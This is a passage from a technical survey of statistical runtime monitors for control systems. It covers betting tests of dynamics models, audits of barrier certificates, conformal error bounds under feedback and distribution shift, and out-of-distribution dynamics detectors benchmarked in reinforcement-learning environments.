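where k is any fixed set of coefficients, d is the number of features and B limits their size. The loss from not knowing the best coefficients grows only with log T, while the evidence grows in proportion to T. As α approaches zero, the extra delay therefore becomes negligible relative to the total. At α = 0.05 the bound says little. With two features, B = σ = 1 and T = 1,000, it allows a loss of more than 16 in log-wealth, whereas an alarm needs only 3.0. The practical case for the method therefore rests on experiments.

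In one of them, the line has 13 cells and the agent chooses left 90 per cent of the time. The average times to an alarm at α = 0.05 were:

| Monitor | Best fixed parameters (steps) | Learning while running (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal monitor that knows the wind | 130 | |
| Mixture with coordinates | 175 | 350 |
| Score-based | 650 | 1,200 |
| Transition-wise | | 2,100 |

The transition-wise monitor estimates the probabilities separately for every cell and action, so it must learn the effect of the same wind again in each cell. The monitor with coordinates pools the evidence from all cells. The score-based monitor, adapted from the alignment monitors of Henzinger and colleagues, also pools evidence but uses only the probability that the model gave to the observed outcome. It therefore has few parameters to learn, but it cannot distinguish a move to the left from an equally probable move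 to the right.

### The blind spot of score-based bets

In the line world, the middle of the model's range gives a slip probability of 0.25 for either action. The true probability is 0.05 when the agent chooses right and 0.45 when it chooses left. If the agent chooses left 90 per cent of the time, slips make up 41 per cent of all moves, and the score-based monitor can accumulate evidence against the model from the excess. If the agent chooses each direction half the time, the two errors cancel and slips make up exactly 25 per cent of moves. No bet based only on the predicted probabilities can then detect the errors, however long the run.

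A change in the agent's behaviour can leave a monitor unable to detect errors in the model, even if the wind hasn't changed. Henzinger and colleagues designed their method to estimate an average score, so this is a limitation of using it to test the model.

### Results on 925 instances

Kurečka and colleagues ran the monitors on 18 Markov chains from a standard verification benchmark and five grid worlds, with various errors in the models, for a total of 925 cases. They simulated 300 runs of 10,000 steps for each case. Wherever the model was correct, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5 per cent.

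The detection comparison covered the 210,221 runs in which an ideal monitor with access to the true probabilities raised an alarm. With all three monitors using projection, the mixture missed 5.0 per cent of these runs, the score-based monitor 15.8 per cent and the transition-wise monitor 21.5 per cent. The mixture was faster than the score-based monitor in 35.3 per cent of runs and slower in 11.6 per cent, and most of the rest were ties. The transition-wise monitor was competitive mainly on small models and where the same states recurred often.

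Adding coordinates helped most in the grid worlds, where the mixture detected nearly twice as many faulty runs as it did without them. This test favours coordinates, because a wind that blows the same way everywhere is the kind of error they reveal. An engineer who does not know what will go wrong cannot choose features to suit the error.

The slowest case took 6.5 milliseconds per step on one processor core. Computing time depends on the number of possible next states and hardly at all on the size of the model.

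### Auditing a learned barrier certificate

Cao and colleagues test a barrier certificate by betting against it. The certificate is a function B whose value must not rise on average from one step to the next. If this drift condition holds everywhere in the safe set, a system starting at x₀ stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − B(x₀). A neural network trained as a certificate on finitely many samples may violate the condition from the outset, and a change in the dynamics may break it later.

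Their monitor multiplies its wealth at each step by

1 + λ·(B(next state) − B(current state))

where λ lies between 0 and 1/B(current state), and the monitor chooses it before seeing the next state. The upper limit keeps the factor non-negative. If the drift condition holds, the expected factor is at most 1 for any such λ, so the test needs no model of the dynamics or the noise.

Setting λ to its upper limit at every step makes the wealth equal to the current barrier value divided by its initial value. Cao and colleagues instead raise λ when B has been rising recently and set it to zero when B has been falling. They give older changes less weight because otherwise a long early fall in B could mask a later rise.

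One test simulated an oscillator with an invalid neural barrier 1,000 times from each of 1,000 starting states. The alarm rate exceeded the nominal 5 per cent for 79.0 per cent of the starting states with the adaptive λ and for 24.0 per cent with the simple ratio. In another test, an added disturbance invalidated the certificate and 47 per cent of runs raised an alarm, although none left the safe set.

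#### A robot arm with faulty commands

Cao and colleagues also monitored π0.5, a vision-language-action policy (a neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements). In simulation, it controlled an arm that had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate or put a wine bottle on a rack. The faults rotated the motion commands by up to 180 degrees or pushed the hand with a constant force. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left a box around the workspace. They built the barrier for each task from 20 fault-free runs, and an alarm locked the arm in place.

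They varied the alarm threshold over the 300 steps of a run, starting from α = 0.1 and the corresponding constant threshold of 10:

| Alarm threshold | Guaranteed limit on false alarms | Unsafe runs out of 180 with faults |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | | 83 |
| Rising from 3.7 to 10 | 27% | 19 |
| Constant at 10 | 10% | 40 |
| Falling from 546 to 10 | 10% | 65 |

The rising threshold performed best, but it no longer guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 10 per cent. Cao and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable for thresholds fixed in advance, because if the threshold drops below 1/α at any step, some valid evidence process will exceed the false-alarm limit α.

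None of the 30 fault-free runs raised an alarm, but 30 runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of about 9 per cent. The false-alarm guarantee applies only if the learned barriers satisfy the drift condition when there is no fault, and there is no proof that they do.

In some drawer and bowl runs, the fault drove the arm out of the box in 35 to 39 steps, or about two seconds, before the monitor had accumulated enough evidence to trigger a stop. Some stops were also unnecessary for safety. A push of 10 newtons never drove the arm out of the box, yet it triggered the stop in 15 of 30 runs, and the number of completed tasks fell from 12 to 10.

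### Making a smaller margin earn its certificate

With an ordinary monitor, the controller keeps relying on the model as long as the monitor raises no alarm, even if the data have been uninformative. Trakas and colleagues' controller instead starts with a large robustness margin and adopts a smaller one only after the data have provided evidence for it.

The margin has to cover the loss at each step, which is how far the safety function h falls below its predicted value. For each candidate margin, the null hypothesis is that the probability that the next loss exceeds the margin is at least some limit, say 10 per cent, throughout the test. The monitor bets against this hypothesis. In one example, its wealth is multiplied by 1.05 after a step in which the margin covers the loss and by 0.55 otherwise. If the null hypothesis is true, the expected factor is at most 0.9·1.05 + 0.1·0.55 = 1. The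 monitor certifies the margin when its wealth reaches 20, which takes at least 62 steps.

Each loss above the margin cancels the gain from about 12 good steps, so the wealth grows in the long run only if such losses occur in less than about 7.5 per cent of steps. A margin with a true risk of 9 per cent will therefore usually fail to be certified. Smaller stakes would eventually certify it, but more slowly, so Trakas and colleagues average the wealth over several stakes.

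Testing all candidate margins together does not require dividing the error probability among them. Any loss that exceeds a large margin also exceeds every smaller one, so a larger margin always has at least as much evidence in its favour as a smaller one. This ordering keeps the probability of any false certificate at or below δ, the same bound as for a single test.

#### A known safe margin

The method assumes that the initial margin covers every possible loss and that, in every state, some input satisfies the safety condition with this margin. This brings back the hard bound that the statistical approach was meant to avoid. In the main simulation, a robot drives through a maze while random disturbances move it by at most 1 cm per step, and the initial margin is exactly 1 cm, so the assumption holds by construction. For the vehicle, a margin calculated for θ between 6 and 9 would fail on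 ice, and the controller would have no proven margin to return to.

#### Bounded growth in risk

A certificate shows, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the risk was below the limit at some time during the test, but not that it is still that low. Trakas and colleagues therefore assume a known bound on how much the risk can have grown since then, based on changes in the state, the input and the distribution of disturbances. The controller may use a certified margin only if the certified limit plus this bound stays below a second, higher limit.

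Deriving the bound requires considerable knowledge of the system. The general construction uses limits on how strongly the true dynamics respond to states and inputs, how concentrated the losses can be, and how fast the disturbance distribution drifts. In the simulations, the method is given the drift limit and the fact that disturbances are equally likely in all directions.

They also tested what happens without any allowance for growth in risk, in the maze and in a corridor with obstacles. The certified limit was 20 per cent, the higher limit was 30 per cent and δ was 20 per cent. The drift limit was 0.0005 per step in the slow cases and 0.005 in the fast ones:

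| Environment and drift | Average margin with the allowance | Average margin without it | Runs that exceeded the 30% limit without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, slow | 62% of initial | 57% of initial | 16% |
| Corridor, fast | 100% | 64% | 20% |
| Maze, slow | 62% | 59% | 5.5% |
| Maze, fast | 100% | 66% | 12% |

With the allowance for drift, no run exceeded the limit, but under fast drift the controller learned almost nothing it could use. The allowance alone uses up the gap between the two limits within 20 steps of the start of a test, so a certificate expires almost as soon as the controller obtains it. Under slow drift, a certificate can last up to 200 steps. The controller starts new tests every 50 steps to replace certificates that expire.

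The benefit also depends on how tightly the engineers can bound the growth in risk. With different limits in the maze, a general bound left the average margin at 97 per cent of its initial size, and the mean travel time stayed at 54.4 seconds. A bound based on the exact shapes of nearby obstacles reduced the margin to 52 per cent and the travel time to 51.3 seconds.

The guarantee concerns the risk at each step, and a 30 per cent risk per step accumulates quickly. Trakas and colleagues derive a bound on the probability of leaving the safe set at any time during a run. With the limits used in the table, this bound reaches 100 per cent after 14 steps, or 2.8 seconds in the maze. Every simulated run with the full allowance still reached its goal without a collision, because a loss larger than the margin does not always take the robot out of the safe set.

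## Error bounds calibrated on past prediction errors

Trakas and colleagues' controller needs an initial margin that covers every possible loss, which designers often do not have. Split conformal prediction derives a margin from data by ranking a model's past errors and using one of the largest as a bound on the next error. It assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution, but the bound holds only with a chosen probability, and only if the next error arises in the same way as the earlier ones.

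### From a list of errors to a bound

The designers fix the model first and then record its errors on data that played no part in building it. Suppose the braking vehicle's model predicts a drop in speed of 0.75·u, and nine steps gave these absolute residuals in m/s, sorted by size:

0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.14

The designers choose a bound that the next error exceeds with probability at most α. They use the k-th smallest of the n past errors, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. With nine past errors and α at 20 per cent, k is 8 and the bound is 0.09. The next error exceeds this bound only if it is the largest or second largest of the ten. If the ten errors are equally likely to come in any order, the probability of this is at most 20 per cent. With α at 10 per cent, the bound rises to 0.14. At 5 per cent, k is 10, which is more than the number of past errors,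 so the bound is infinite. A finite bound at 5 per cent requires at least 19 past errors.

The premise, called exchangeability, is that reordering the errors does not change their joint probability. Independent draws from a single distribution satisfy it.

The 80 per cent coverage is an average over all the lists the designers might have recorded. A formula in *Collective Tube Model Predictive Control With Distribution-Free Joint Safety Certificates* (Calafiore, 2026) implies that about one in five lists of nine scores gives a bound that covers less than 70 per cent of future errors. Longer lists and higher ranks reduce this risk. With 200 scores and α at 10 per cent, the basic rule uses the 181st smallest. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) uses the 196th, which gives 90 per cent confidence that the bound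 from this particular list has the target coverage.

### How feedback breaks the guarantee

A controller uses the bound to choose its inputs, and those inputs affect the errors. Suppose the true braking strength θ is 6 and the designers calibrate the bound while braking gently, at u = 0.2. The model's error is 0.03 − w, which is at most 0.08. A controller that adopts 0.08 as its margin expects full braking to remove at least 0.67 m/s per step, so it plans to stop from 20 m/s within 29.9 m. At full braking, however, the error is 0.15 − w, which is at least 0.10, so every step violates the bound and the vehicle needs at least 30.8 m to stop. Because its margin was small, the controller braked late and then had to brake hard, where the bound does not hold.

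Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give an example in which calibration makes a safe system unsafe. The state x must stay above zero, and a safety filter based on a barrier function requires the model to predict safety with a margin for model error. In the model, x changes at a rate equal to the input u, but the true rate is −(1 + x)·u, so the input moves the real system in the opposite direction. During calibration, u is always −0.3, which moves the real system away from the boundary, and every run is safe. The errors from these runs give a margin of about 1.34. To satisfy this margin, the filter applies a large positive input, which increases x in the model but drives the real system across the boundary in every run. The error also exceeds the margin every time.

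### Coverage on average over time

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, drops exchangeability and corrects the bound while the system runs. It replaces the fixed α with a value that changes after each step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − eₜ)

Here eₜ is 1 if the error exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers αₜ, which widens the next bound, and an error within the bound raises αₜ slightly. Once αₜ falls to zero, the bound becomes infinite and no error can exceed it, so αₜ stays within a narrow range. Adding up the updates shows that, after T steps, the share of misses differs from α by at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + λ)/(λT), whatever caused the errors.

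With α = α₁ = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, this limit is 17/T. It is 1.7 percentage points after 1,000 steps but 63 points after the 27 steps of one full stop, so the guarantee is weak for a single stop.

Suppose the vehicle has 10,000 dry-road errors in memory when it brakes fully on ice, with αₜ at 0.2. The first five bounds are too small, and the vehicle travels about 10 m before the method corrects them. The method soon settles into a repeating cycle of four infinite bounds and one that is too small. Average coverage is 80 per cent, as guaranteed, but no bound is both correct and useful. The cycle continues until ice errors make up about 1 per cent of the memory, which takes about 100 steps, as long as the vehicle needs to stop from 20 m/s. The method would adapt sooner with a shorter memory.

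In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) use the method to decide when a learned safe policy should take over from the controller that pursues the task. They describe the result as a soft safety guarantee. In a simulated driving task with obstacles, the task controller alone spent 287 of 1,000 steps in states that the learned safety function rated unsafe. Switching at a fixed threshold reduced this to 140 steps, and the adaptive version with α = 0.1 reduced it to 20. Switching also reduced the number of goals the car reached per run, from 5.9 with the task controller alone to 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 0.8 with the adaptive version. The step counts cover states rated unsafe, not collisions, and an error in the learned safety function would distort them.

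The standard update makes the same adjustment after a near miss as after a disaster. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, call this "severity-blindness". They multiply eₜ by 1 + βc, where c is the cost of the constraint violation on a scale from 0 to 1. With this change, the long-run share of steps with a violation is at most α, and the average cost per step is at most α/β. On a hill-climbing car benchmark with α at 10 per cent, the share of steps with a violation fell from 5.98 to 1.53 per cent. The proof assumes that some input always satisfies the constraint with the current margin. Wu and colleagues suggest ensuring this with a recovery manoeuvre such as emergency braking, though that may not be enough on ice.

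A single error bound for all states must be wide enough for the state with the largest errors. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore fits separate upper and lower limits that vary with the state, and uses the lower one as a barrier constraint in a predictive controller. The margin can then be large where errors are large and small elsewhere. The method relies on the same adaptive update, so its coverage after a shift also holds only over the long run.

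### Calibrating on whole runs

An error bound that holds with a given probability at each step is less likely to hold throughout a manoeuvre of many steps. To keep the risk of any error exceeding its bound during a 27-step stop below 10 per cent, the designers could allow a risk of 0.37 per cent per step, but a finite bound at that level requires at least 269 exchangeable errors. Trajectory-level calibration instead records one score per run, such as the run's largest error. Nine stops then give a finite bound that covers every step of the tenth stop with 90 per cent probability, however strongly the errors within a stop depend on one another.

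Calafiore calibrates a tube around whole error trajectories and uses its cross-sections to tighten the constraints of a predictive controller. The system is linear, with a fixed feedback gain K, so the deviation e from the plan follows

eₜ₊₁ = (A + BK)eₜ + wₜ

The planned inputs do not appear in this equation. If the disturbances do not depend on the state or input, replanning cannot change the errors, and designers can produce valid calibration runs by replaying recorded disturbances. The braking vehicle does not meet this condition, because the unmodelled part of its braking grows with the input u.

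This certificate covers one planning horizon, and the risks add up each time the controller replans. Calafiore states that an unlimited run has no hard guarantee unless the designers add a robust backup controller. The guarantee in *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) weakens similarly because its upper bound on the total probability of a violation grows in proportion to the length of the drive.

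### Allowing for a shift in advance

Weighted conformal prediction gives more weight to past errors from states and inputs close to the planned ones. In *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou, 2026), the weight falls exponentially with distance. The unknown new error has weight 1, and the calculation treats it as infinite. If each of the nine errors in the example had a weight of 0.4, the infinite error would have 22 per cent of the total weight, so no finite 80 per cent bound would exist, which is reasonable far from the data.

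The guaranteed coverage is 1 − α minus a weighted sum of distances between probability distributions. Each distance measures how much the joint distribution of the errors changes when one past error and the new one are swapped. The sum is zero if the errors are exchangeable. Otherwise, it depends on errors the model has not yet made, so designers have to assume an upper limit on it. Srinivasan and colleagues use the weighted bounds in a predictive controller that steers towards regions where the model is accurate. In simulations of a car and a quadcopter, this controller was safer than controllers with a fixed error bound or no bound.

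Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues set an explicit budget for the shift. In each episode, they run the current controller with margin r and calibrate a threshold q from the largest error in each run. The next margin r′ must satisfy

r′ ≥ q + κ·|r′ − r|

where κ limits how much the largest error can change per unit of change in the margin. If r is 0.20, q is 0.07 and κ is 0.3, the next margin is 0.10 instead of 0.07. The formula for κ uses limits on how strongly the true dynamics and the controller respond to changes, and its value can grow exponentially with the length of a run. Their proof that the margin settles near a fixed value requires κ to be below one third.

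They tested this on a simulated robot in a maze of 17 obstacles, with a coverage target of 90 per cent. A margin calibrated only once covered the errors in 66.8 per cent of runs. Recalibrating after each episode without the budget raised this to 87.2 per cent, and adding the budget raised it to 99.8 per cent. No run was unsafe under any of the three methods, even when the margin failed to cover the errors.

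*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) presents the same group's earlier method, which handles a pedestrian who reacts to the car. The method needs a safety radius that is already valid for the first controller. In both methods, the budget covers only shifts caused by changing the controller, not other changes such as a road icing over between episodes.

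### Ranks as evidence of a change

A conformal test martingale uses the ranks of the errors to test whether they are exchangeable. For each new error, let p be the share of all errors so far, including the new one, that are at least as large, with a random adjustment that spreads p evenly between ranks. If the errors are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1 (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026, *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*). Any payoff that averages 1 under this distribution is therefore a fair bet, so the monitor can multiply its wealth by the payoff after each error and raise an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, as before. One such payoff is 0.5/√p, which is high when an error is unusually large.

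Suppose the vehicle drives onto ice after the nine errors listed above. The first ice error is the largest of ten, so p lies between 0 and 0.1, and a value of 0.05 multiplies the wealth by 2.2. This error then joins the list, so the second ice error looks less unusual. If every p is the midpoint of its possible range, the wealth peaks at 9.7 after eight steps and then declines without reaching 20.

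Comparing new errors with a fixed reference set avoids this contamination, but a finite reference set differs slightly from the true distribution. A bettor can profit from that difference even if nothing has changed. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) uses a scheme that charges a fee for each bet, in proportion to its size and to the uncertainty about the reference distribution. With a standard 95 per cent confidence band and an alarm threshold of 20, an alarm takes at least five steps on ice with 1,000 reference errors and at least 62 steps with nine. The total false-alarm probability is at most 9.75 per cent, which includes the chance that the band is wrong.

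*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reuses a frozen reference set without proving that the bets remain fair, so the evidence for its false-alarm rate comes from tests on 50 streams in which nothing changed. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) avoids the approximation by calculating the exact probability of each new rank, given the earlier ones. With nine reference errors, the first new error has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding them all. If it does, the chance that the second also exceeds all nine rises to two in eleven.

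A late change is also hard to detect quickly, because a bettor can lose most of the initial wealth before it happens. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that the standard method's detection delay can grow in proportion to the time before the change. Like Liu and colleagues, they divide the wealth among bettors who start at different times, so that the delay grows only logarithmically with that time.

### A model that was wrong from the start

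A conformal test martingale tests whether anything has changed since the reference data, and it counts unusually small errors as evidence of change as well as unusually large ones. The monitors of Kurečka and colleagues test whether the model is right. Their null hypothesis allows the system to change at every step, provided it stays within the uncertainty set. The two tests can therefore give opposite results. The values in the table are for full braking, a predicted speed drop of 0.75 m/s and an uncertainty set from 6 to 9.

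| True braking strength θ | Size of the errors (m/s) | Test for change | Test of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 7.5 to 2 | At most 0.05, then 0.50 to 0.60 | Alarm | Alarm |
| 2 from the first recorded error | 0.50 to 0.60 throughout | No alarm | Alarm |
| Rises from 6 to 7.5 | 0.10 to 0.20, then at most 0.05 | Alarm | No alarm |

In the second row, the errors are large but exchangeable, so their ranks provide no evidence, however long the vehicle drives. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) shows the same problem in a classifier. When a harmful shift was present from the first observation, the martingales did not grow. When it began slightly later, only a small fraction of 50 runs detected a shift that reduced accuracy by more than 10 per cent.

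A conformal bound calibrated on the same ice would still be valid, but it would be between 0.50 and 0.60 m/s. The safety proof allows errors of at most 0.20 m/s, so comparing the two numbers before deployment would show that the model is wrong. This comparison is impossible with a monitor that uses only the ranks of the errors, because ranks don't preserve their size.

The test for change can also raise an alarm when neither the vehicle nor the road has changed. If θ is 6 and the reference errors come from gentle braking at u = 0.2, none of them exceeds 0.08. The first emergency stop then produces errors of at least 0.10 at every step, even though θ = 6 is within the uncertainty set and the stopping-distance guarantee of 36.4 m still holds.

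## Warning signals from learned dynamics models

Conformal bounds work with any dynamics model, including a neural network learned from data. Such a network has no parameter range like [6, 9] that data could rule out, so a monitor has to use other signs that the network no longer fits.

### Training an ensemble

In model-based reinforcement learning, a network learns from recorded transitions to predict the next state. The policy, or learned controller, is then trained on these predictions instead of on the real machine. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this makes model errors more harmful than in ordinary prediction, because training searches for actions with high predicted reward, and the predicted reward may be high only because the model is wrong.

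A common safeguard is to train several networks, often five. Each starts from different random weights and usually learns from a different random resample of the data. Their predictions tend to coincide where data are plentiful and to spread out where data are scarce. If the M networks predict f₁ to f_M, with average f̄, their disagreement at state x and input u is

D(x, u) = (1/M) Σ ‖fₘ(x, u) − f̄(x, u)‖²

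*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) describes how a probabilistic ensemble separates randomness in the environment from uncertainty due to limited data, which more data would reduce. Each network in the ensemble predicts a distribution over the next state. The width of the distributions represents randomness, and the differences between them represent uncertainty due to limited data.

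A controller can compute the disagreement D for an action before taking it. If D is high, it can choose another action, plan fewer steps ahead or collect more data. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) describes a method that subtracts D from the reward when training four-legged robots, which keeps the policy away from states poorly covered by the model's training data.

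### Disagreement, prediction error and novelty

High disagreement means the networks lack data for this state and input. High prediction error means the machine did not behave as they predicted. High novelty means the current state, or the combination of state and input, is unlike the training data. A simple novelty score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a state lies from the training average relative to the variation in the training data.

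Suppose five networks have learned the braking vehicle's behaviour on dry roads, where θ is 7.5. After training on all brake commands, they predict speed drops of 0.74, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.76 m/s for one step of full braking. After training on gentle braking only, they have to extrapolate to full braking, and they predict drops of 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95 m/s. The table ignores disturbances and gives the square root of D in m/s.

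| One step of full braking | Disagreement | Error of the average prediction | Novelty of speed and command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, trained on all commands | 0.006 | 0 | Low |
| Dry road, trained on gentle braking only | 0.14 | 0 | High |
| Ice, trained on all commands | 0.006 | 0.55 | Low |

In the last row, the networks agree but are all wrong. Their disagreement, D, depends only on the state and the input, which contain no information about the ice, so D is the same as on a dry road. Adding more networks or more dry-road data would not help.

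Novelty can also rise later, as a consequence of the change. If the vehicle begins to brake on ice at 20 m/s, 36.4 m from the obstacle, then after 0.7 s it is going too fast to stop in the remaining distance even on a dry road. Data from successful dry-road stops contain no such combination of speed and distance. The prediction error already reveals the ice after 0.1 s.

Prediction error is available only after the action, and it can be high simply because a transition is hard to predict. Haider and colleagues' 2023 Probabilistic Ensemble Dynamics Model (PEDM) accounts for expected randomness by drawing several possible next states from the distribution predicted by each network in its ensemble. Its score is the squared distance from the observed state to the nearest of these samples.

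Disagreement between value estimates has the same limitation. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha et al., 2025) trains an ensemble of critics, networks that estimate future reward, to disagree on simulated data with altered dynamics. It deploys the policy only if their disagreement on a sample from the target environment is below a threshold. A critic's output depends only on the state and the action, so this check cannot distinguish two environments in which the same states and actions lead to different outcomes.

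### Disagreement over long predictions

Policies are often trained on predictions that run for many steps, with each prediction serving as the input for the next. Singh tested how well disagreement tracks the resulting error in a published model of the ANYmal D robot. Over 100 steps, or two seconds, the rank correlation was 0.90, so disagreement was a good guide to which predictions were worse, but it greatly understated the size of the errors. Only 4.6 per cent of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68 per cent for a calibrated estimate. A controller that used this spread as a safety margin would leave far too little room for error.

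The ranking can fail too, particularly in models that work from camera images. These models compress the images into a latent state, a list of numbers that summarises the scene, and predict how that state will change. Berger and colleagues studied such models on four simulated control tasks. Predictions that started from unfamiliar states drifted back towards regions with plenty of training data, and disagreement fell even as the predicted motion diverged from the real motion. An ensemble that predicted physical quantities directly became unstable instead, so its disagreement rose along with its error.

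*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.678 between disagreement and prediction error when actions came from trained policies, but only 0.027 when actions were random. The signal was therefore informative mainly near the training data, although it is meant to detect departures from that data.

### Errors that rise in normal runs

Out-of-distribution dynamics detection is the task of noticing that a system's transitions have changed since training. A typical test starts a fault partway through a simulated run and checks whether the detector's scores are higher afterwards. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen score from the faulty part exceeds a randomly chosen score from normal operation. A value of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation.

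Comparing scores before and after the fault in the same run can be misleading. Suppose the vehicle's model is less accurate at walking pace than at 20 m/s. Its errors then rise towards the end of every normal stop, and a detector that tracks this rise will appear to detect any fault that starts halfway through the stop.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) removed this advantage by pairing each faulty run with a clean run from the same random seed and comparing their scores at the same time step. A rise common to both runs therefore no longer counted as detection. The study tested eight detectors against nine faults in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing. One detector, which measures how quickly neighbouring trajectories separate, had an AUROC of 0.901 in the before-and-after comparison but 0.539 in the matched one. It scored 0.812 even on clean runs, where nothing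 happened at the supposed start of the fault. PEDM fell less, from 0.935 to 0.874, and ranked first. Ensemble disagreement scored 0.720.

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, November 2026) extended the same researchers' earlier test to 15 detectors and six environments, with ten separately trained policies in each. Eight of the detectors, including PEDM, separated the early and late parts of completely clean runs. This artefact also distorted comparisons between methods. Taking the agent's actions into account seemed to raise the AUROC by 0.09 in a pilot with one policy and before-and-after scoring, but the gain was 0.01 with ten policies and matched scoring.

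These results matter for simple alarms already in use. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) applies a fixed threshold to a world model's prediction errors, on the grounds that these errors stay largely flat after training. Engineers would need to check whether that holds for each machine and each phase of its task.

### What matched comparisons found

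The November study also introduced a detector called ACTI. It uses one network to predict the next state from the current one and another to predict the current state from the next. ACTI compares how probable the observed transition is under each network, measures how far this comparison departs from its normal value at the same time step, and averages that difference over the last 20 steps.

The main comparison covered four faults that the researchers could apply in every environment: sensor noise, missing readings, a sudden shift in the readings and a stuck actuator. The false-positive column gives the share of clean scores above a threshold that catches 95 per cent of the faulty ones. The delays are based on a different threshold, which about 5 per cent of clean scores exceed.

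| Detector | AUROC | False positives | Average delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty (Mahalanobis distance) | 0.827 | 38.5% | 53.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 34.5% | 27.1 |
| Prediction error of one network | 0.911 | 24.0% | 11.8 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 22.0% | 12.5 |
| ACTI | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11.1 |

A detector that raised alarms at random on 5 per cent of steps would have an average delay of about 20 steps, so the delay for disagreement is not evidence of timely detection.

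A version of ACTI with only the forward network had a similar AUROC and raised its alarms about two steps sooner, so ACTI's lead does not come from its backward network. Mittag and colleagues recommend this simpler version. Averaging over 20 steps made the largest difference they measured, adding 0.040 to the AUROC at medium fault severity but also adding four steps of delay.

Three of the four shared faults corrupt the recorded observations and leave the machine's motion unchanged, so the main ranking says little about a change in dynamics. A separate test comes closer to the ice example. It multiplies every change of state by a constant factor, as if the machine's mass or friction had changed. The researchers could apply this fault reliably in three environments, with these AUROC values:

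| Signal | LunarLander | Acrobot | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty (Mahalanobis distance) | 0.545 | 0.537 | 0.835 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.536 | 0.587 | 0.843 |
| Prediction error of one network | 0.686 | 0.868 | 0.833 |
| PEDM | 0.790 | 0.948 | 0.727 |

In LunarLander and in Acrobot, a swinging two-link arm, the novelty and disagreement scores performed close to chance, and the error-based scores were clearly better. But in Breakout, a simple video game, even the Mahalanobis distance did well, which suggests that the altered motion soon produced unfamiliar screens.

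When a fault affected Acrobot's motion only after certain actions, no detector's AUROC exceeded 0.65. Small changes are also harder to detect. In the LunarLander benchmark, PEDM's AUROC for scaled dynamics fell from 0.927 at high severity to 0.608 at the lowest severity tested.

### A detector with two statistics

Prediction error also misses faults in which each step looks normal on its own. The detector in *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) works without a dynamics model. For each component of the state, it computes the average of the last ten values and a similarity score that falls as the latest value departs from the other nine. An isolation forest, an algorithm that looks for points that are easy to separate from the rest, then rates how unusual this pair of numbers is.

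DEEDEE had a higher AUROC than PEDM in 23 of 24 tests with noise that was correlated over time. Correlated noise changes the shape of a sequence more than it changes the error of any one prediction. Training DEEDEE took about two seconds, compared with four minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER, an earlier detector that computes 794 statistics to DEEDEE's two.

PEDM, however, did better than DEEDEE on four of five severe, abrupt changes to a simulated reaching arm. When the researchers severely altered the arm's actions or pushed it with a strong external force, PEDM scored between 0.95 and 0.99 and DEEDEE between 0.65 and 0.72. DEEDEE did better when they severely changed the arm's mass, scoring 0.72 to PEDM's 0.56, and on four of the five milder changes. A vehicle that might meet both ice and a slowly failing sensor would benefit from running both detectors, but would get more false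 alarms.

Aljaafari and colleagues label the steps before a fault as normal and the steps after it as abnormal, so drift within a run could have affected their figures. DEXTER, which works similarly to DEEDEE, did not separate early from late steps in the clean runs of the November study, but that study did not include DEEDEE itself.

This labelling goes back to the first benchmarks. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, applied eight types of fault in seven environments and scored ensembles of five recurrent networks by their prediction errors. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro published a smaller benchmark that year, with altered gravity and corrupted images. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, objected that such tests used noise that was independent at each step, whereas dirt on a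 camera lens causes the same error repeatedly. They added correlated noise and introduced DEXTER. The 2026 benchmarks keep many of the older faults but replace the before-and-after comparison with matched clean runs.

### Feeding errors back into a safety filter

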